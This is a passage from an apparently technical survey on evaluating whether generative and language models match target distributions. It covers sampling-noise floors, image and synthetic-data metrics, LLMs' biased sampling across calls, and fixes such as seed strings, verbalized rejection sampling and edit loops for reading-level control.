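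A single excess score needs a margin of error, because the floor is only an average. In about 13% of runs of 100 flips, a fair coin lands heads at least eight times more or fewer than 50, which is an excess of at least 0.04. Subtracting the floor also understates large errors. If a coin that should be fair lands heads 70% of the time, its measured TV after 100 flips averages 0.20. This is the true distance, because chance deviations above and below 70% cancel out, but subtracting the floor of 0.04 reduces it to 0.16. Rennard and Xypolopoulos acknowledge this bias. When they needed an exact correction, they used squared distances, which allow the noise to be subtracted without bias.

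The reference data can be noisy too. Rennard and Xypolopoulos compared models with real survey groups, some of which had only 20 members. To check their formula for the floor, they split larger groups into random halves and measured the TV between the halves, which differ only by chance. The measured TV was 1% to 2% above the prediction. Comparing reference data with itself this way works for any score, even one with no formula for the floor. But the groups must be the right size, because the expected TV between two halves is twice the floor for the full group. Each half has fewer people, and both sides of the comparison are noisy.

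Ignoring the floor can produce false findings. In Rennard and Xypolopoulos's raw scores, models seemed worst at simulating rare combinations such as Black Republicans and Republican atheists. Surveys contain few such people, so the real shares are uncertain. Among groups of at least 100 respondents, the models' error was not clearly related to how rare the combination was.

The floor also helps to identify sets of outputs that are individually correct but have the wrong distribution. *Limits of Confidence in Diffusion* (2026) reports a floor of 0.0054 for token frequencies, based on independent draws from a small model's training data. At one setting, all 2,000 of the model's samples were correct and distinct, but the TV between their token frequencies and those of the training data was about 0.16, or 29 times the floor.

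### Open-ended outputs

Reading levels and survey answers fall into a few categories that researchers can count, but two generated photographs are almost never identical. Researchers therefore usually convert each real and generated sample into an *embedding*, a list of numbers chosen so that similar samples have similar lists. They can then treat the samples as points in space and compare how the real and generated points are distributed.

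For years the most popular score for images was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which treats the features of real and generated images as two normal distributions and measures the distance between them. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem et al., 2018) showed that very different models could have similar FIDs. One model produced reasonable faces but too many dark pictures, and another produced more varied faces with more visible flaws.

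*Precision* is the share of a model's output that the real distribution could have produced, and *recall* is the share of the real distribution that the model could have produced. If real pictures are half cats and half dogs, a model that produces only cats can have a precision of 1 but a recall of at most 0.5. A difference in proportions can count against either measure, so the full result is a curve of possible precision and recall pairs. At the point on the curve where precision and recall are equal, both are 1 minus the total variation distance between the two distributions.

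Later researchers mostly replaced the curve with two numbers. A common method draws a sphere around each real sample, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated samples that fall inside at least one sphere, and recall is the share of real samples inside similar spheres around the generated ones. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, pointed out that an unusual real sample has distant neighbours and therefore a large sphere, so a model can raise its precision by generating many samples near it.

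Naeem and colleagues proposed two replacements. *Density* counts the real samples whose spheres contain each generated sample, averages the counts and divides by k, so a generated sample near an isolated real sample adds little to the score. *Coverage* is the share of real samples whose spheres contain at least one generated sample. When the real and generated distributions are identical and the two sets are large and equal in size, the expected density is 1 and the expected coverage is 1 − 1/2ᵏ. With k = 5, a perfect generator therefore has coverage of about 0.97.

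*How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues, 2022) measures whether a model generates typical and unusual samples in the right proportions. *α-precision* is the share of generated samples that fall in the smallest region containing a fraction α of the real data. *β-recall* is the share of real samples that fall in the smallest region containing a fraction β of the generated data. If the distributions match, the region containing the most typical 90% of real samples should also contain 90% of the generated ones, and likewise for every other fraction. A share of 99% would also be a fault, because the model would be producing too few unusual samples.

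A program that copies random training records can do well on all these scores. Its outputs have the same distribution as the training data, so they are realistic and varied, but none is new. This matters for medical data, where a copied record may reveal a patient's information. In a 2020 competition to generate intensive-care records, the winning entry added random noise to real patients' records. When Alaa and colleagues reassessed the 16 entries, the winner had competitive precision and recall but was among the most prone to copying.

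A third score, *authenticity*, measures copying. A generated record counts as a copy if it is closer to its nearest training record than any other training record is to that record, and authenticity is the share of generated records that don't count as copies. The rule also flags records that weren't copied, including, for one-dimensional data, about two-thirds of new records drawn from the same source as the training data. A fair benchmark is therefore the authenticity of real records held out of training, rather than 1.

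More recent work has found flaws in most of these metrics. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six measures of realism and six of variety on simple artificial data where they knew how a sound metric should behave. Every metric failed many of the tests, and none reliably detected a large difference in one dimension when many other dimensions were identical. Density, which should be about 1 for a perfect model, rose to about 200 in some tests with poor data. Räisä and colleagues concluded that no existing metric can show whether a model is good in absolute terms, but they recommended some for particular comparisons between models.

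*Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) calibrates both metrics to fall linearly as the share of bad samples grows, with the aim of making their absolute scores meaningful. *CADMA* (2026) addresses overcounting in ordinary coverage, where one generated sample that lies within the spheres of fifty real samples makes all fifty count as covered. CADMA instead pairs each generated sample with at most one real sample and counts the pairs. In four tests with known answers, its average error was 0.027, compared with 0.035 for Clipped Coverage, 0.209 for ordinary coverage and 0.355 for β-recall. CADMA's developers designed these tests, and Clipped Coverage did slightly better on one of them.

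Sykes, Simon and colleagues (2025) argue for returning to the full precision-recall curve in *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models*. Precision and recall scores can both reach 1 for very different distributions if the same outputs are possible in each. But the curve is hard to estimate, and for one of their methods the guaranteed accuracy worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the target concerns one attribute, such as reading level, it is usually safer to measure that attribute and calculate the total variation (TV) distance between its distribution and the target.

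### Checks that connect the two levels

A *shuffle test* shows whether outputs are related to their own items. The researcher calculates an item-level score, then reassigns the outputs at random among the items and recalculates the score several thousand times. Reassignment doesn't change the overall distribution of outputs, so any drop in the score must come from breaking up the original pairs. In a survey, the researcher should swap outputs only between people who answered the same question. Otherwise a model could pass just by predicting which questions get high answers.

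The test needs more than a handful of items. Of the 90 possible arrangements of the publisher's six measured levels, 10 have no hits, so chance alone would produce a batch with no hits one time in nine. Passing the test is also weak evidence of accuracy. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, GPT-4.1's predictions beat all 10,000 reassignments but were less accurate than the average answer.

The best constant baseline is the mean for squared error, the median for absolute error and the most common value for the hit rate. Researchers should calculate the baseline without the answer they are trying to predict. *Item-Mean Surrogates* divides the participants into five groups and predicts the answers in each from the averages of the other four. As with the test scores, predictions that do worse than this baseline may still contain some information about individuals.

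People don't always give the same answer twice, which limits how well any model can predict them. Researchers can estimate the limit by asking the same people the same questions again after a few weeks. If each answer consists of a stable part and independent noise, the correlation between the two occasions equals the stable part's share of the variance, and no predictor can explain more than that share. If the retest correlation is 0.61, a predictor's correlation with the answers can be at most 0.78, the square root of 0.61. A good predictor could do better than the person's own earlier answer, because that answer contains noise too.

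Some researchers instead divide a model's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. A model's accuracy can exceed this rate. Someone who chooses "agree" nine times out of ten will give the same answer twice 82% of the time, but a model that always predicts "agree" will be right 90% of the time. The ratio can also be high for a predictor that uses no information about the person. On one dataset in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, the constant baseline's accuracy was 92.6% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers.

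*Repeated calls* with the same prompt show where the variation in a model's outputs comes from. Suppose 70% of the answers across many personas are "agree". Each persona might produce "agree" 70% of the time, or seven personas in ten might always produce it and the rest never. One call per persona can't distinguish these cases. With two calls per persona, the two answers from the same persona match 58% of the time in the first case and always in the second.

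Repetition also measures the model's own noise. Rennard and Xypolopoulos ran one set of survey questions four times and found an average TV of 0.119 between runs, at least as large as the sampling noise in the real groups. A difference of that size between two prompts could easily be chance. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) applies the same idea to different software for running a model. It compares the estimated distance between two versions with the "self-noise floor", the distance between one version and an independent copy of itself. With more repeated queries, the estimate fell to this floor for two settings that used the same underlying code, but settled at a positive value for two versions that differed. The method requires independent samples, so later calls shouldn't include earlier answers.

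### Errors in the measuring tool

Classifiers, language models and human raters all make mistakes when they measure a text's level. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time and divides its errors evenly between the other two levels. If the publisher receives a large batch in which every text hits its target, the measured hit rate will be only 80%, but the measured mix will still be a third at each level because the errors cancel out.

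Errors in one direction distort the measured mix as well. If the classifier labels a fifth of level-1 texts as level 2 and makes no other mistakes, the same flawless batch will have a measured hit rate of 93% and a TV of 0.07. These errors can also hide a bad mix, since a batch with true shares of 42%, 25% and 33% would appear to have a third of its texts at each level.

Researchers can correct the mix if they know the classifier's error rates. For a property that a text either has or lacks, the correction is

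true share = (measured share − f) ÷ (t − f)

where t is the share of texts with the property that the classifier detects, and f is the share of texts without it that the classifier wrongly flags. If t is 0.9, f is 0.2 and the classifier finds the property in 55% of texts, the true share is 0.35 ÷ 0.7 = 50%. The individual labels remain as unreliable as before, and 18% of the texts that the classifier flagged still lack the property. To estimate the error rates, researchers need to label a sample by hand, preferably from the outputs of the model they are testing, because a classifier may make different mistakes on other texts. Using the same model as writer and judge is risky, since it may misjudge a text in the same way that it miswrote it.

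Some outputs can't be measured, for example when a model writes a paragraph instead of choosing an option. Arabi and colleagues exclude these from their test scores and report how often they occur. The scores and this rate should be reported together. If a fifth of the outputs are unusable and the rest match the target exactly, the TV is 0 when the unusable outputs are excluded and 0.2 when they count as an extra category.

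### What to report

| Report | Compare it with |
|---|---|
| Hit rate, and mean absolute error for ordered values | The constant baseline and shuffled outputs |
| Correlation within each question | The limit estimated by asking people twice |
| TV, and Wasserstein-1 distance for ordered values | A perfect sampler with the same number of draws, or two samples of the reference data |
| Realism, variety and authenticity of open-ended outputs | The same scores for real data that the model never saw |
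| Agreement between repeated calls | The agreement that the target distribution implies |
| Error rates of the measuring tool | Hand labels for a sample of the model's outputs |
| Share of unusable outputs | TV with these outputs as an extra category |

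## Can a language model draw from a distribution it is told to follow?

Most of the language models tested cannot reliably draw from a distribution they are told to follow when each draw comes from a separate call. They tend to repeat the same acceptable answer, so the outputs taken together don't match the distribution even though each one is acceptable. However, the models can usually state the requested distribution correctly, and some prompting methods bring their draws close to it.

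### One draw per call

Jang and colleagues also tested distributions other than the 70/30 split, for which GPT-4o answered "A" in all 200 calls. When they asked for a 50/30/20 split among three options, the model chose the first option 98% of the time. When they asked for an even split among the numbers from 1 to 5, it gave the same number in 94% of its answers. Swapping the probabilities of A and B changed all 200 answers to B, so the stated percentages did affect the output, but the model gave the more probable option every time in both versions.

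GPT-4o did little better when asked simply for something random. It returned 42 in 78% of calls when asked for a random integer from 1 to 100. When the prompt ruled out 42, it never returned that number, but it returned 37 in 52% of calls. It returned 7 in 97% of calls when the range was 1 to 10.

Across five target distributions, GPT-4o's draws had a mean total variation distance of 0.52 from the target. A perfect sampler with 200 draws would average about 0.04 on the same targets, according to the sampling floor formula, so chance accounts for very little of the error.

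Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, found the same kind of bias in a practical task. They asked six models to write 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions each, one per call, with the correct answers spread evenly over positions A to D. GPT-4o put 46.8% of its correct answers at B and 5.5% at D, so a student who always chose B would get almost half of the test right. Another task asked for descriptions of people in coats, with seven coat colours in equal shares. Llama 3.3 made 96% of the coats green.

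Predictable choices can also be a security problem. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told models to act as a patrol that inspects one of four servers on each request, choosing each server equally often. An attacker who watches the patrol will target the server it inspects least. If the patrol is perfectly even, the attack succeeds 75% of the time. Over 1,024 calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C 70% of the time and server D only 0.1% of the time, so an attack on D would succeed 99.9% of the time.

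### Results for newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024. Jang and colleagues repeated the main tests on five other instruction-tuned models, with these results:

| Model | Favourite integer from 1 to 100 | Its share of answers | Mean TV, separate calls | Mean TV, lists of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
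| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 0.29 | 0.00 |

GPT-5.4 did clearly better than GPT-4o, producing 59 different integers in 200 calls rather than 15, but its mean TV is still about seven times that of a perfect sampler. Claude Sonnet 4.5, also much newer than GPT-4o, answered 47 every time. All six models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, so the table may overstate the problem in current systems.

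### Why temperature cannot restore the mix

If a model's raw scores for A and B differ by a gap g, softmax at temperature τ gives

probability of A ÷ probability of B = exp(g / τ)

For a 70/30 split between A and B, A must be 2.33 times as probable as B, which corresponds to a logit gap of 0.85 at a temperature of 1. Jang and colleagues measured a gap of 14.75 in GPT-4o, which makes A about 2.5 million times as probable as B. Raising the temperature to 2, the highest value the model's interface allows, still leaves A about 1,600 times as probable. A 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17.

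Stating the target made the gap wider. Without any instruction about probabilities, the gap between A and B was only 6.5.

Removing the interface's temperature limit would not solve the problem, because different targets need different temperatures. For a target of 40/30/15/10/5, Jang and colleagues calculate that GPT-4o would need a temperature of at least 56 just to get the ratio of the first two options right. High temperatures also raise the probability of every irrelevant token. When Gu and colleagues tried temperatures of up to 10, the draws still failed statistical tests, and the models often failed to answer in the required format.

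### What instruction tuning changes

Jang and colleagues measured sampling after each training stage of OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released a version from every stage. The base model had a mean TV of 0.236. This rose to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example responses, to 0.411 after training on pairs of better and worse responses, and to 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

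More training does not always have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder is the Qwen2.5 base model trained further on a very large amount of non-instruction text. Its mean TV was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.540.

In these comparisons, the base models saw three worked examples in the prompt and the tuned models saw none, so the prompt could explain the results. To rule this out, Jang and colleagues took the difference between the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) of a base model and its tuned version, and added varying amounts of it to the base model while keeping the prompt fixed. Qwen2.5's mean TV rose from 0.198 with none of the difference to 0.459 with all of it, and to 0.519 with 125%, which goes beyond the released model.

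Gu and colleagues saw a similar change in the probabilities themselves. When asked for a random digit, the base version of OLMo-3 7B gave each digit a probability between 6% and 14%, while the version trained to reason gave 69% to the digit 3.

One plausible cause is that most of this later training scores each answer separately, so a model does best by always giving the top-scoring one. But supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't use such scores, also raised the TV. The OLMo-2 stages build on one another, so the experiment doesn't show what each would do alone. The matched comparisons cover only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and even the base models did poorly on the two uneven five-way targets, with TVs of 0.30 or more. In one exception to the pattern, the tuned Llama 3.1 8B came within 0.02 of a 70/30 target that its base model missed by 0.15.

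### Many draws in one reply

A user can also ask for all the draws at once. Zhao and colleagues compared this with asking for each draw in a separate call, using 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 15 distributions that ranged from a 70% coin to curves with many extreme values. Each model produced 1,000 draws in a single reply and another 1,000 in separate calls, and the researchers used a statistical test to check whether the draws could have come from the target.

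In single replies, the median model passed the test for one of 15 distributions. GPT-4o did best, passing six, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each passed two. With separate calls, ten of the 11 models passed none, and Llama 4 Scout passed only the coin test.

With 1,000 draws the test is strict, since a 70% coin fails if its share of heads is off by about four percentage points. But in separate calls, most of the models missed the coin's target by about 30 points, as they would if they always gave the more likely side.

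Single replies do better because the model can see its earlier draws. Consider a rule that involves no chance at all, which is to choose whichever option is furthest behind its target share. For a 70/30 target, it produces

A B A A A B A A B A

and then repeats. Every block of ten has exactly seven As. Under separate calls, the same rule has no earlier draws to look at, so it always makes the first choice in the sequence, which is A. A model that is completely predictable can therefore get the mix right in a list, whereas separate calls can only get it right if the probabilities inside each call are right. More calls make the measured shares more precise, but they settle at the model's own distribution, wherever that is.

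Jang and colleagues found this dependence on visible history when they varied the length of GPT-4o's lists. One-item lists had errors as large as those of ordinary calls. Two-item lists cut the total variation distance by at least 40% on each of the four targets tested, and with five-item lists it was at most 0.20 on all of them.

The match to the target worsens again in very long lists. When Zhao and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, the distance from the target rose steadily once lists exceeded about 1,000 draws. They describe this as a balance between correction, as the model compensates for earlier draws, and drift, as errors build up over a long text. This part of the study covers only these two models and two distributions.

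A list with the right shares isn't necessarily random. GPT-5.4's ten lists of 20 matched all five of Jang and colleagues' targets exactly, although 200 random draws would have missed by about 0.04 on average. GPT-4o's lists were in nearly the same order each time, and its coin flips mostly alternated. A user who kept only the first item of each list would again get the same answer every time. Shuffling each list removes the patterns in the order, but the counts still vary too little from one list to the next.

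Separate calls can share a history if the user pastes the earlier draws into each new prompt. Gu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro then spread its choices fairly evenly over the ten digits, although it tended to avoid digits it had just used. When it saw only the latest draw, its choices were still strongly biased. Even with the full history, its draws didn't form a bell curve when the target was a normal distribution. The method is also slow, because each call has to wait for the one before.

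### Describing a distribution instead of sampling from it

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, used the term "knowledge-to-simulation gap" for the difference between stating a distribution and sampling from it. In their first experiment, they told models the bias of a coin and compared three ways of having them express the distribution. The models' next-token probabilities for H and T were far from the stated bias, while sequences of 30 flips and percentages written as text were much closer.

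They then asked models to estimate how groups such as Democrats or women had answered survey questions. The mean TV from the real answers was 0.229 for GPT-4's written percentages, 0.278 for its sequences of 30 answers, and 0.550 for its next-token probabilities. The next-token probabilities were less accurate than assuming that every answer was equally common, which would have given a mean TV of 0.363.

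Meister and colleagues define the gap as the percentage by which total variation (TV) is higher for the sequences than for the written percentages. It ranged from 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 44% for Anthropic's Opus. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because 30 draws from the exact distribution would still differ from it by a TV of 0.115 on average.

Jang and colleagues report a far larger gap, with a mean TV of 0.52 for sampling and 0.03 for describing, but they classify the tasks differently. They count a list of draws in one reply as a description, whereas Meister and colleagues count it as simulation. The describing task in Jang and colleagues' study is also easy, since the prompt states the percentages and the model only has to repeat them. In one version, GPT-4o wrote the percentages and an ordinary program made 200 draws from them. The error of 0.03 is no more than those draws would produce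 by chance.

Survey questions are a better test, because the model has to estimate the percentages itself. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, each with five possible answers. When they asked the model once per question for the distribution of answers, its estimates had a mean total variation distance of 0.22 from the real results. The mean distance was 0.46 when they had the model answer each question as 100 different personas and pooled the answers.

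Personas do worse partly because the model often gives the same answer each time it plays the same persona. Jang and colleagues ran 100 combinations of persona and question 50 times each, and 57 of them produced the same answer every time. These fixed answers distort the total because real people who share a description don't all agree. Choosing personas to match the people who had actually answered each question didn't help, with a TV of 0.48. Describing the distribution worked better even where the model was less well informed. On the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, its descriptions had a TV of 0.34, while its personas had 0.49. However, a description can't replace personas in a study that needs individual answers, because it doesn't contain any.

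Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, object that the distribution a model describes may not reflect how it behaves. They asked three models to answer the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, as typical respondents from various countries. On 37% of the questions, the most common answer in the described distribution was not the one to which the model gave the highest probability when it had to choose. A description can therefore score well even if its top answer is one the model would rarely or never give.

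They also found that descriptions tend to be too flat, which can inflate scores for populations with evenly spread opinions. When they ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely OLMo-3.1-32B's descriptions matched them, without asking the model to answer as any of them, Mongolia came second even though the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolian opinion was spread almost evenly.

Liu and colleagues propose a weighted average of the two distributions:

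balanced = w × (probabilities when answering) + (1 − w) × (described percentages)

Across six models, this raised the share of questions on which the leading answers agree from 71.6% to 95.6%, but it also raised the mean TV from human opinion from 0.288 to 0.338. Someone who wants to know what a deployed model will say needs data on its behaviour, because the description alone can mislead. For estimating public opinion, the average is less accurate. The answers models choose and the descriptions they give were about equally good guides to the most common human answer.

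### Better wording and step-by-step reasoning

Prompts that explain the problem have mostly failed. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o how skewed its earlier answers had been, showed it 20 correctly distributed examples and asked it to reason in steps. None of their seven corrections brought the mean total variation distance below 0.43.

Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, tested coins with 101 different biases and found that the prompt's wording affected the results, but no wording was best for every model. For Llama 3.1 70B, stating only the probability of a 1 gave an average total variation distance of 0.25, and stating the probabilities of both outcomes halved it. Longer reasoning helped Llama slightly but did not consistently improve GPT-4.1-nano or Qwen2.5.

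In theory, the most promising correction that Jang and colleagues tried was a standard sampling algorithm. For a target of 70% A and 30% B, the model writes down a random number between 0 and 1, then answers A if the number is below 0.7 and B otherwise. But GPT-4o's "random" numbers for this target all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A. For two of the five-option targets, the final answer usually didn't match the number the model had written.

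### Seed strings

Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, get around this by having the model write a long random string and calculate its choice from the string. Models often add up the characters' numerical codes and take the remainder after a division. Suppose the string is "q7Z", and the model answers A if the last digit of the sum is 0 to 6 and B if it is 7 to 9. The codes are 113, 55 and 90, which add up to 258, so the answer is B.

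The string doesn't have to be very random, because small amounts of randomness accumulate. Suppose a model is flipping a fair coin by checking whether the sum is even, and each character independently has an even code 75% of the time. After one character, the sum is even with a probability of 75%. After ten, the probability is

½ + ½ × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 50.05%

Misaki and Akiba prove a general version of this result and a related result for strings whose characters depend on one another. They measured performance by the Jensen-Shannon divergence over 100 draws, averaged over ten runs. They use natural logarithms, so their values are about 0.69 times the base-2 values. In the table's coin task, the coin should land heads 30% of the time. In the other task, one of nine words should appear 36% of the time and each of the others 8%.

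| Model | Coin, plain prompt | Coin, seed string | Nine words, plain prompt | Nine words, seed string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.111 | 0.004 | 0.297 | 0.045 |
| GPT-4o | 0.117 | 0.010 | 0.290 | 0.034 |
| o4-mini-high | 0.086 | 0.013 | 0.062 | 0.019 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.110 | 0.002 | 0.261 | 0.011 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.138 | 0.018 |
| Random number generator | | 0.002 | | 0.014 |

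With the plain prompt, GPT-4o scored 0.117, exactly the score of a coin that always lands tails. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer, came close to a real random number generator. GPT-4o didn't, but its large improvement is evidence against Jang and colleagues' broader conclusion that algorithmic reasoning can't fix the failure. Their algorithm depended on one short number, which the model chose from a narrow range, while a string spreads the choice over many characters.

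Seed strings have limits too. Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often get the arithmetic wrong. A model may also take a shortcut, such as using only the first character, and then any bias in how it starts its strings carries over to the answers. Each draw also requires extra text, which adds up over thousands of draws.

### Varied wording

If a model gives the same answer to the same prompt, changing the prompt may change the answer. Misaki and Akiba tried this with 50 paraphrases and a random order of options. The answers matched even targets well and skewed targets much less well. A model that always picks the first option will produce an even mix when the order is random, but not a 70/30 one.

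For survey personas, Jang and colleagues randomly varied the order of the answers, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. This reduced GPT-4o's mean TV from 0.46 to 0.36, a 21% improvement at no extra cost, but asking for a description was still much more accurate. Varying the order and the phrasing accounted for nearly all of the gain. Changing only spaces, punctuation and opening words produced about an eighth of the gain, and raising the temperature to 1.5 produced about 15% of it.

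When answers barely vary, almost any added variety would lower TV, so a lower TV alone doesn't show that the new variety resembles real disagreement. Some of it does, since the correlation between party differences among the personas and those among real respondents rose from 0.57 to 0.68. But the method can worsen the match when a question has few options. With Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the mean TV on eight two-option questions from 0.15 to 0.22. It also makes a persona's answer depend on which wording it happened to receive, which matters if a researcher wants to read that answer as one person's opinion.

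### Randomness from outside the model

*Verbalized rejection sampling*, the method that Xiao and colleagues propose, splits the work between a program and the model. For a coin that should give 1 in 70% of cases, the program first flips a fair coin and shows the result to the model, along with a description of both coins. The model then decides whether to keep the result. It should keep every 1 and three out of seven 0s. Of 14 flips, seven 1s and three 0s would remain on average, which is the required 70/30 split. In general, the model should keep a result x with probability

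P(x) ÷ (M × Q(x))

where P is the target distribution, Q is the program's distribution and M is the largest value of P(x)/Q(x). If the model rejects the result, the program flips again.

The model still has to choose at random whether to keep each 0, so its bias remains, but it distorts the result less. If the model keeps half of the 0s when it should keep 43%, the final share of 1s is 67%, about three points below the 70% target. For Llama 3.1 70B, the average total variation distance over the 101 coins fell from 0.20 with direct sampling to 0.06. A perfect sampler would average about 0.03 with the same 100 draws per coin.

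Xiao and colleagues also tested whether the new prompt alone explained the gain. When they removed the outside randomness by fixing the program's coin flip at 1, the average error was 0.12. It rose to 0.18, close to that of direct sampling, when they also told the model to calculate the acceptance probability correctly. With the same instruction, the full method had an error of 0.07, so the coin seems more dependable than the prompt. The method works best when the target is close to the coin's distribution. If the model's bias is equally large in both tasks, the proof guarantees an advantage over direct sampling for biases of up to 0.43 when the target is 70%, but only up to 0.05 when it is 95%.

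A simpler option is to put a random number in the prompt. Gu and colleagues gave Qwen3 models a number between 0 and 1 and asked them to turn it into a draw from the target distribution. Models with at least 8 billion parameters passed the statistical tests for both random digits and a normal distribution. The 4-billion-parameter model passed only for digits. Letting the model run code can also work, but when Gu and colleagues tested this with Gemini models, each call started a fresh copy of the software and produced the same number. Telling the model to initialise the random number generator from the current time fixed this for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 didn't always follow the instruction.

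When the user already knows the target distribution, the program can do all the sampling. For the medical test, it could pick a position at random for each question and tell the model to put the correct answer there. The test would then have the right mix of answer positions as long as the model followed each instruction.

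## How often does a single output have the property that was requested?

How often an output matches the request varies greatly with the property requested. Models usually come close to a requested length of a few hundred words, but they usually miss a narrowly defined reading level. Questions that a model writes to be "hard" may be no harder for students than those it writes to be "easy".

### Reading level from a single prompt

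In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026) asked three commercial models for English reading passages on four topics, at five levels of difficulty and two lengths. The models returned 38 passages each, 114 in all. A program measured each passage's difficulty by averaging the results of four readability formulas, which estimate a US school grade from features such as sentence length and word length. A passage was a hit if this average fell in the range for the requested level.

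GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash each hit the range 31.6% of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast hit it 21.1% of the time. A model that wrote every passage at Level 3, regardless of the request, would have hit it about 20% of the time.

The misses followed a pattern. The last column of the table is the middle of each range plus the average error that Zhou and colleagues report for that range.

| Level requested | Permitted grades | Average grade of the passages, across models |
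|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–8 | about 4 to 5 |
| 2 | 8–10 | about 6 to 7 |
| 3 | 10–12 | about 17 to 18 |
| 4 | 12–14 | about 22 to 25 |
| 5 | 14–20 | about 26 to 29 |

All three models put the levels in the right order on average but exaggerated the differences between them.

Length was easier to match. With help from the program, the passages were on average 7% to 12% away from the target of 300 or 600 words. The program asked for up to 40% more words than the target, because texts in a pilot had come out short, and it requested a new passage when the length was too far off. The "single prompt" method therefore took about two attempts per passage, though it never retried because of difficulty.

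Length is harder to control in longer texts. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, 2026), eight models stayed close to limits of 50 to 200 words, but with a limit of 1,000 they wrote between 280 and 881 words, depending on the model. A 280-word answer is within that limit, but someone who wants about 1,000 words can't get them by setting a 1,000-word limit.

### A loop that measures and edits

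Zhou and colleagues then tested a loop in which ordinary code makes every decision and the model only edits. The loop starts from an existing passage and a target level.

1. The program calculates the passage's grade and stops if it is in the permitted range.
2. Otherwise, the program chooses a type of edit: replacing words, restructuring sentences, or both.
3. The model makes that edit and leaves the rest of the passage alone.
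4. The program checks what share of the original names, numbers and keywords remain. It combines the three shares into a fidelity score, with weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, and rejects the edit if the score is below 0.72.
5. The program keeps the edit if the new grade is in the range or closer to its middle. If not, it discards the edit and tries another type.

The loop stops after at most five rounds. In 240 runs, 80 per model, it reached the range 92.5% of the time with GPT-5 mini, 95.0% with DeepSeek V3.2 and 98.8% with Grok 4.1 Fast. It took fewer than two rounds on average, and the mean fidelity score was 0.92 or 0.93.

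The first experiment started from a topic and the second from a finished passage, so Zhou and colleagues can't say exactly how much of the improvement came from the loop. But for the two models tested in both experiments, the hit rate rose by 61 and 78 percentage points, and the different starting points alone are unlikely to explain such large increases.

The remaining errors were mostly at the ends of the scale. At Levels 2 to 4, the average grade was within 0.23 of the middle of the range. On average, passages at Level 1 were too hard by 0.66 to 1.02 grades, and those at Level 5 were too hard by 1.61 to 2.12. Level 1 extends only one grade either side of its middle, so an average error of 1.02 means that some of those passages fell outside the range.

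A more basic limitation is that the same formulas guide the edits and decide whether they succeeded. Zhou and colleagues call the hit rates "close to tautological" as evidence about the difficulty of the text. Cutting a long sentence about quantum mechanics in two lowers its grade without making the physics simpler. The fidelity check can also miss changes in meaning, because changing "increased by 20 percent" to "decreased by 20 percent" keeps every name and number. The experiment shows that a loop can bring a computable score into a chosen range. Testing whether readers find the passages easier would require human judges or a measure that the loop didn't use.

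Hit rates also depend on how strictly a study defines a hit. Many studies use the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), which has six levels of language proficiency from A1 to C2. *Analysing Zero-Shot Readability-Controlled Sentence Simplification* (2024) counts a sentence as successful if it is within one level of the target. With six equally common levels, random outputs would pass this test 44% of the time, compared with 17% for an exact match. Measuring tools also add errors. The program that *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses to rate texts was off by half a level on average compared with another program's ratings.

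### A formal definition of controllability

A low hit rate can mean that a model can't produce the requested value, or that it can but doesn't when asked. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases using definitions from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with bringing a system to a desired state.

They treat a conversation with a model as a system that starts with opening text and receives a prompt at each turn. The *reachable set* for an opening contains every value that some sequence of prompts can produce from that opening. A model is *controllable* on a set of values if, after some number of turns, it can reach all of them from every opening.

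Nobody can try every prompt, so Cheng and colleagues relax the definition. They allow a small error, ignore values with a probability below a threshold p, and require only that a value be reachable from most openings (90% in their experiments). If three out of four openings can lead to a five-character text, that length is controllable at a 75% standard but not at 90%.

They also prove how many samples are enough. If there are N possible values, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, a set of m independent samples will include every value whose probability is p or more, provided that m is at least N and

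m ≥ ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p)

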